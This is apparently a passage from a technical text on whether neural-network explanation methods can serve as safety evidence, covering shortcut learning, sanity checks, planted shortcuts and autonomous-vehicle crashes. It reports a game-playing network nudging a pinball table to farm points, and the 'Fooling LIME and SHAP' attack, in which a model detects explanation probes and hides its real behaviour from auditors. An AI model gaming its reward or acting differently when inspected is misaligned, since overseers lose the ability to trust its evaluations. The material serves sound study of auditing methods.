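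### Why a good test score is not enough

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to stand, and the machine prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of each image. The word appears on 90 percent of the images with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without. A network that responds only to this word is right 90 percent of the time. Engineers who set aside a random tenth of the images for testing will measure the same 90 percent, because the word is just as informative in those images. At a hospital where every image carries the word, the network would diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

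Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and suggest that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of it. Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

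Testing a network on data from another source can expose a shortcut. Researchers often score diagnostic networks by AUC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the AUC of networks trained on one public collection of chest X-rays fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on other collections. Such a drop shows that something the networks learned didn't carry over, but engineers still have to identify it.

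### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would change the output:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

where f is the network's score for one answer, such as "pedestrian". The computer gets all the scores in one backward pass, as an attacker does when making an adversarial example. The question it answers is which pixels the output is most sensitive to at this exact input.

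A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the output. In the small braking network from the previous section, the force rises with closing speed until the speed reaches 1, then stays at 1. At a speed of 1.5 the gradient is zero, so the explanation gives closing speed no importance, even though the brake would be off at a closing speed of zero.

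*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient marked where moving the ball would most change the network's predicted score, so it was largest around the ball, not on it.

Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the regions of a picture that support a particular answer. The middle layers of an image network produce feature maps, coarse grids with high values wherever some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

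αₖ = average over all grid cells of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

Many networks reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a final 7 by 7 grid. Each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide, which may contain both a pedestrian's feet and the crossing.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), corrects the fault in the braking example. Engineers choose a baseline input x′, such as a black picture, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

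IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method divides the difference between the two outputs among the inputs. With a baseline closing speed of 0 and a real closing speed of 1.5, the gradient is 1 for the first two-thirds of the line and 0 after that. Closing speed therefore gets a score of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which is the whole braking force.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, but calls the choice of baseline an open research question. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat always scores exactly zero, even if it affected the model's output.

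The method is appealing partly because it is based on mathematical axioms. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives two of them. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. If two networks always give the same outputs, the method must give the same scores for both, even if the networks compute those outputs differently.

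Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that it is unique under each of four different sets of axioms. These theorems justify the method to anyone who accepts the axioms, but none of the axioms is about how the network will perform on another street.

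### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features. Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in the set S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

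This method switches the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, measures how much the output changes when feature i is switched, and averages that change over every possible order. It also divides the difference between two outputs among the features, but it uses combinations of features instead of points along a line.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features takes 2ⁿ model outputs, which is about a million for 20 features and 3 × 10³⁸ for the 128 pixels of the small taxiing network described earlier. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework built on these values. SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume that features are independent, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). For a car, they can therefore evaluate the network on a wheel speed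 of 100 kilometres per hour and a satellite-measured speed of zero, a combination that may never have appeared in its training data.

LIME fits a surrogate model to a single decision. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches, and make many copies with random patches greyed out.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

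LIME uses regression to find the simple formula that best imitates the network near a given input, and each patch's score is its coefficient in that formula. The engineer decides what counts as near. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the same kind of regression with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

### An alarm with two sensors

Suppose a fire alarm has two smoke sensors, both are on, and the alarm is sounding. In the baseline, both sensors are off and the alarm is silent. In one design the alarm sounds only if both sensors are on, and in the other either sensor is enough.

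A sensor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the alarm's output over every order in which the two sensors can be switched on. In a design where the alarm needs both sensors, the first one switched on adds 0 and the second adds 1. In a design where either sensor is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each sensor comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5 in both designs.

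The table gives the other scores. Integrated gradients needs a smooth function, so the first alarm becomes s₁s₂ and the second s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂.

| Result for each sensor | Alarm needs both | Either sensor suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weight halved for each sensor that is off | 0.67 | 0.33 |
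| Drop in the output if this sensor alone fails | 1 | 0 |

If one sensor fails, the first alarm stays silent but the second still sounds. If each sensor misses one fire in 100, independently of the other, the first alarm stays silent in about 2 percent of fires and the second in 0.01 percent. The first is therefore about 200 times as likely to fail, but an engineer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which alarm was less reliable.

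The scores are correct as defined. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the prediction over combinations of the other features. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), which uses SHAP to explain a disruption predictor, warns that this value is not the change in the prediction when the feature is removed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also acknowledges that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features.

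### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. It distinguishes the two alarms, because silencing the first requires changing one sensor's reading and silencing the second requires changing both.

For a picture, the smallest change that alters the answer is usually an adversarial example, a faint pattern that means nothing to an engineer. Researchers therefore often restrict the search to realistic pictures, for instance by making the changes with a generative network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses a verification program to sort an input's features into those whose changes provably cannot alter the answer, those for which the program finds a change that does, and those it can't classify either way.

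Concept-based tests ask whether a property that people have a name for, such as "painted stripes", raises the score for an answer. The best-known version, testing with concept activation vectors, works inside the network:

1. Run the network on pictures with stripes and on random pictures, and record the outputs of one middle layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction v from "random" to "stripes" now represents the concept.
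3. For each picture of a pedestrian, calculate whether moving the layer's output slightly along v would raise the "pedestrian" score.
4. Report the share of pictures for which it would, and compare that with directions fitted to random groups of pictures.

If stripes raise the score in 95 percent of the pictures and random directions do so in about half, the network probably associates pedestrians with crossings. The test covers only concepts that someone thought to collect pictures of.

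### A source tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier summarises small local patterns in a picture. For horses, the network had an average precision of 81.60 percent and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45 percent, so the scores gave almost no reason to distrust either.

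The researchers explained the decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the layers, dividing each node's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. An input that contributed 7 units of a node's sum of 10 receives 70 percent of that node's share. When the process reaches the pixels, it has divided the whole score among them.

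Most of the score fell on the horse and rider for the neural network, but much of it fell on the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, a line of text crediting the photographer or website. Users of the benchmark had missed this for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this suspicion by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse. These examples show, without relying on the heatmaps, that the tag could decide the older classifier's output.

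The neural network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. This usually gave aeroplane photographs borders of plain blue sky, which the network learned to use. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye. They found it with a program that shrinks all the heatmaps to one size and groups similar ones, so that a person can examine the groups instead of every heatmap. They confirmed the finding by changing how they filled the borders, which strongly affected the network's output.

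In a third case, a network trained to play a pinball video game achieved very high scores, but the heatmaps gave no weight to the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. A real pinball machine would register a tilt and end the ball. Engineers who train a controller in simulation risk the same kind of fault, and they can't detect it from the simulated score.

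### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical examples in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, and positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from publications and websites. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. They also built a second data set, which they expected to be less confounded, from sources in one region of Spain.

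Networks trained on either data set had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On images from the other data set, their AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, a loss of roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The heatmaps used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted image corners, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the images.

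DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The table shows their results as probabilities, converted from log odds.

| X-ray | Predicted probability of COVID-19 | After swapping the letters | Random swaps with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | About 1 in a million | 50 percent | 4 of 1,000 |
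| Positive | 99.995 percent | 98.8 percent | None of 1,000 |

Letters unrelated to the patient's lungs changed one prediction from near certainty to about even odds. The positive image stayed positive, so the letters were not the only basis for that prediction. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds several hundred times. The results in the table come from a single pair of images, so they are better evidence that the shortcut exists than of how often it determines a diagnosis.

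The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, as well as the letters and the image borders. The original networks reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. This confirms that they used at least one of these changes, but it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

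An external test can miss shortcuts that work on both data sets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam still had an AUC of about 0.95 or more on the other data set. If men are more often positive at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and keep its score. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want explanations as well as external tests before any clinical use. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that clinical use of the networks they studied was probably rare or nonexistent. His co-author Joseph Janizek added that the problems become clear only after looking at many images.

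Heatmaps are less useful for finding faults that aren't tied to one part of an image. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) used Grad-CAM on published COVID-19 networks that had scored well on test images from COVIDx, an open data set, and found that they often responded to bone and soft tissue instead of the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that positive and negative images in COVIDx also differed in sharpness and contrast, which affect the whole picture. To find such differences without a heatmap, researchers train a network to detect only one property, such as sharpness, and check whether it can separate the positive images from the negative ones.

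Some failures at a new hospital may not involve a shortcut. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), one network still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82. But the share of cases it detected fell from 42 percent to less than 1 percent, because its cut-off for a positive result had been set on another hospital's data. Engineers needed to change the cut-off, which a heatmap does not explain because it explains the score.

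### Changing the data and the tests

Once engineers know the shortcut, they can change the training data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative images, so that the marks on a hospital's images no longer predict the diagnosis.

Adding data alone may not help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that extra X-rays from another source made a network considerably worse at four of nine diseases on internal tests. Training a network on images with the lesions marked worked better. This network did better on images from elsewhere than one trained on labels for whole images, but the two were mostly indistinguishable on internal tests, so those tests alone would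 have shown little benefit from marking the lesions.

Explanations can also guide testing. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes DETECT, a tool that alters features of an input and sorts the resulting failures by whether the altered feature is relevant to the task. For example, if a pedestrian detector misses a woman when the tool changes the colour of the shop behind her, the network is relying on an irrelevant feature, and engineers should vary the backgrounds in its training pictures. If it misses her when she is turned sideways, it needs more training pictures of people in that position.

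## How far can an explanation be trusted as safety evidence?

Heatmaps helped researchers find real faults in networks, such as reliance on the tag on the horse photographs and the letters on the chest X-rays. But a few successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a fault or point to one that isn't there. To measure that, researchers need networks with known faults, so they damage networks or plant faults in them and then look at the explanations.

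### Scrambling the network

A heatmap can help engineers find a network's faults only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the layers nearest the output. After each stage, they compared the heatmap for a photograph with the original heatmap.

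Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. This method is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values as they pass back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. People easily accept such a picture as an explanation, because it highlights features they would expect the network to use, such as the outline of a bird.

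With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible through several stages of randomization. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph shows through even if the gradients are random. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against an answer, were unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

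Two replies question how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar heatmaps can be correct. They trained a network to tell whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. On this task, guided backpropagation produced clearly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld accept the minimum requirement but suspect it is too weak to rank methods.

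Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a heatmap of pure noise scores very well on these checks, because two noise patterns have nothing in common. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation check, was substantially better than gradient saliency or integrated gradients at finding regions that the network needed.

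A method that passes the randomisation test may still be wrong. Failing it is a warning, unless the task itself explains why the heatmaps stayed the same.

### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal spurious correlations that are not already known, the use that matters more to safety engineers. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they marked the training pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the mark if adding it to other pictures switched the answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time. In the sound networks used for comparison, this happened less than 10 percent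 of the time.

They then gave both kinds of network pictures with the tag and measured how closely each heatmap matched the tag's position on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second for one that ignored it. (SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over several noisy copies of a picture.)

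| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Engineers who suspect the tag will see it in the heatmap, but often they would see it almost as clearly if the network did not use it. On the dog pictures, gradient saliency matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not use it than for the one that did. Every heatmap method performed poorly on the blurred background, and so did tests with concept activation vectors. Those tests gave fewer false alarms, however, and detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them.

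To imitate a shortcut that nobody suspects, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps on pictures without the tag. For every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity between the heatmaps of the network that relied on the tag and those of the sound network was between 0.32 and 0.42. This is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. However, the difference can't show an engineer a tag that isn't in the picture, and in practice there is no sound network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still reveal unknown shortcuts, but it also judges them by comparing networks with and without the shortcut.

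Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Half the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
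|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps correctly lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, but a neutral rating would hardly stop a product from going into use. Only people who had received the warning and saw the concept test rejected the faulty network. The training pictures lowered the rating of the non-faulty network as much as that of the faulty one, so they seem to have made people doubtful in general.

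These results are consistent with the discovery of the horse tag, which appeared often enough to show up in the heatmaps the researchers examined. Engineers have the best chance of finding a shortcut if they examine many pictures from every class and explain the answer that the shortcut would make more likely. Even then, they may miss a shortcut that has no clear location, such as blur.

### Disagreement and manipulation

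Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same decision, hoping they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared most about the list of top features. If two methods each list five features and have three in common, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6.

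Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on eight models and four data sets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86 percent of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are implemented correctly, because they compute different things. This is why LIME and Shapley values gave the same sensor different scores in the fire alarm example. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails should test that directly by switching the sensor off.

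*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. It treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other debugging and validation. Agreement makes the results easier to use, but methods can agree on scores that hide a danger, as Shapley values and integrated gradients did for the fire alarms.

A supplier can also build a network to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP run a network on altered inputs, such as pictures with grey patches, that never occur in use. Suppose a supplier's diagnostic network relies on a hospital tag in X-rays. The supplier adds a detector for grey patches and a second, sound network that takes over when the detector finds one. LIME then describes the sound network, while patients get their diagnoses from the one that relies on the tag. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated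 such an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), with classifiers that discriminated on real data but looked harmless in the explanations. An assessor can avoid triggering the detector by testing the network on genuine X-rays with and without the tag, because those contain no grey patches.

### What the scores can't reveal, even in principle

A further limit comes from mathematics. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a slightly higher closing speed would make a network brake harder or more gently, and has only the attribution scores to go on. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that under four conditions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss:

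1. The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline.
2. The scores are linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the engineer is asking about.
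4. The set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise straight lines elsewhere. Even moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition for the behaviours engineers usually ask about.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two conditions. Gradient saliency and LIME are outside the theorem.

Call the two possible behaviours A and B. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all networks with behaviour A, that the engineer correctly answers A. Let sensitivity be the same for B. The theorem says that

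specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An engineer who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

An attribution method that satisfies completeness can give the same score to networks that respond differently to small changes in input. Suppose closing speed is the only feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 10 metres per second. In one network, braking force rises steadily from 0 to half its maximum at 10 metres per second and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 60 percent at 8 metres per second, falls to half at 10 and keeps falling. Closing speed scores 0.5 in both, because completeness requires the score to equal the change in braking force from the baseline. Yet a slightly faster approach makes the first car brake harder and the second brake more gently. A third network might brake at half force at both 0 and 10 metres per second but respond strongly to small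 changes around 10, and closing speed would then score zero.

In general, a designer can keep the behaviour near the real input unchanged and produce any score by adjusting the output at the baseline. By linearity, the argument also applies to networks with many features, since a possible network ignores all but one of them.

The theorem concerns the worst network in the set, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables of numbers, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests were about single pixels,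 while engineers usually look at whole regions of a heatmap, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap can point to a tag.

Several options remain despite the theorem. The gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change to the input, and all the methods do if the model is linear. Engineers can also change the input and rerun the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on X-rays.

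Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a check needs to be reliable. In their example, ten pixels can each change by 5 percent, the output can't change faster than the input, and a change of more than 1 percent in the output counts as sensitivity. About 20,000 runs then detect a sensitive network more than 90 percent of the time and never misclassify an insensitive one. For one pixel, their formula gives five runs. If the number keeps growing at the same rate, 20 pixels need about 200 million. Testing one particular change, such as removing the whole tag, takes far fewer runs, but the tester must already suspect that the tag matters.

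### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a network performs internally. One obstacle is that a single node often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It takes the outputs h of one layer, converts them into a longer list of features z, and then reconstructs h from that list:

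z = TopK(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂), ĥ = W₂z + b₁

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies false alarms about hazards on construction sites. It uses four times as many features as the layer has outputs and keeps 32 for each input. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as an excavator.

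*BlueGlass* (2025) gives an example where this seems to have worked on an object detector. For each feature, the researchers collected the 64 image regions that activated it most strongly, and a person looked for what the regions had in common. One feature responded to hands. It was active when the detector reported a knife or phone that was unclear or absent, which suggests that the detector sometimes used the hand as a shortcut. Engineers could check this by photographing empty hands and counting the false detections.

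Other results suggest caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 percent of the variance.

In tests on real network activity, autoencoders whose feature extraction was partly random did about as well as ordinary trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties of the input from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the network's behaviour by editing features. People can therefore find a convincing name for a feature even if the autoencoder has learned little about the network.

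*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports mixed results for autoencoders. They have shown promise with scarce or corrupted data, especially when the model's shortcut is simple, and can reveal mislabelled examples. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, where safety engineers most need help.

Researchers are also trying to detect learned shortcuts without having a person inspect each explanation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer depend on each other, then looks for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds.

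*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tests the network more directly, by removing one patch of the picture at a time and measuring how the answer changes. In this study, networks with the same architecture differed substantially in how much they relied on shortcuts, depending on how they had been trained, so an explanation of one version of a network is poor evidence about a retrained version.

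### Should engineers rely on explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be as complicated as the network, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that for data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age and test results, interpretable models are often just as accurate.

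This argument is strong for a controller that receives five numbers about the traffic ahead, because engineers could write the controller as a short set of rules and check each one. The argument is harder to apply to a system that uses camera images, because nobody can write such rules for recognizing pedestrians. Krishna and colleagues note that deep networks are often more accurate than simpler models.

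Some researchers build interpretable structure into image networks instead. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network designed to show what each patch of a picture contributes. Its heatmaps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so they meet the minimum requirement from 2018. Engineers would still have to check that the network relies on the right patches.

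In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should give more weight to validation, meaning evidence that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They think a reliable system may be acceptable even if nobody can explain it, and they regard an explainable system without enough testing as only provisional. They warn that a poor explanation can make people trust wrong advice. But they don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and they ask for explanations where the burden of providing them is reasonable.

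Their argument depends on how good the validation is. The COVID-19 networks did well on new images from the same sources, so only images from other sources could expose their fault. A heatmap that highlights the lettering is a good reason to collect such images.

Safety engineers have proposed giving explanations a limited role. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, examined a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They identified points in the safety argument where explanations could serve as evidence, and concluded that explanations are valuable but can't assure safety on their own. This view best fits the results of the controlled tests, provided each explanation leads to an experiment on the network itself.

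### What the evidence supports

**Producing hypotheses to test** is the best-supported use of explanations, since tests with edited images confirmed that networks relied on the horse tag and the X-ray lettering. Engineers lose the time it takes to run an experiment if a heatmap raises a false alarm, but they can't conclude from normal-looking heatmaps that the network has no shortcuts.

**Investigating incidents** is a reasonable use of explanations when investigators have the recorded input and the exact version of the network. Suppose a car hit a cyclist that its network had failed to detect, and the heatmap highlights a reflection in a shop window. Investigators can remove the reflection from the recorded image and run the network again. If it now detects the cyclist, the reflection mattered in that image. The second run is stronger evidence than the heatmap, which only helped investigators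 choose what to change.

The evidence that explanations **help an operator** is much weaker. In the dog study, people who had time to think but no warning still did not reject the faulty network. A driver who has to take over within seconds can't edit the image and run the network again. To claim a safety benefit, a manufacturer would need a trial in which operators face the same decisions with and without explanations, including cases where the system is wrong.

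None of these results supports using explanations to **demonstrate a failure rate**. A heatmap covers one decision, and even a thousand sensible heatmaps don't give the probability of an accident. Explanations might help indirectly by raising an assessor's confidence before testing begins, because under conservative Bayesian inference a more confident assessor needs fewer failure-free tests. To justify the extra confidence, the assessor would need to know how often networks with sensible explanations have failure rates well below the required limit.

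## What has deployment shown about the evidence gathered before it?

A system in use meets situations that no test engineer selected, and its developers learn how reliable their earlier evidence was. The results so far are mixed. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Detailed investigations of one Uber crash and one Cruise crash have shown what the developers had overlooked.

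### A pedestrian outside a crossing

One night in March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. KQED reported that the system detected her about six seconds before impact but did not determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels more than 100 metres in six seconds and needs about 22 metres to stop.

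The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the delay to the way the software predicted movement. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation documents that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

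The main technical gap was therefore in the requirement. Engineers who derived simulated tests from it would have placed pedestrians only at crossings, and the car could have passed every test.

The other safeguards also failed. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing one. Uber was relying on a person to catch the software's mistakes, so it needed evidence of how well people supervise a system that rarely requires intervention, and simulating the software alone could not have provided that.

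### What the car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors after that collision that led to the dragging: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It therefore tried to pull over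 instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision with another car, but it was dangerous here because the woman was under the taxi.

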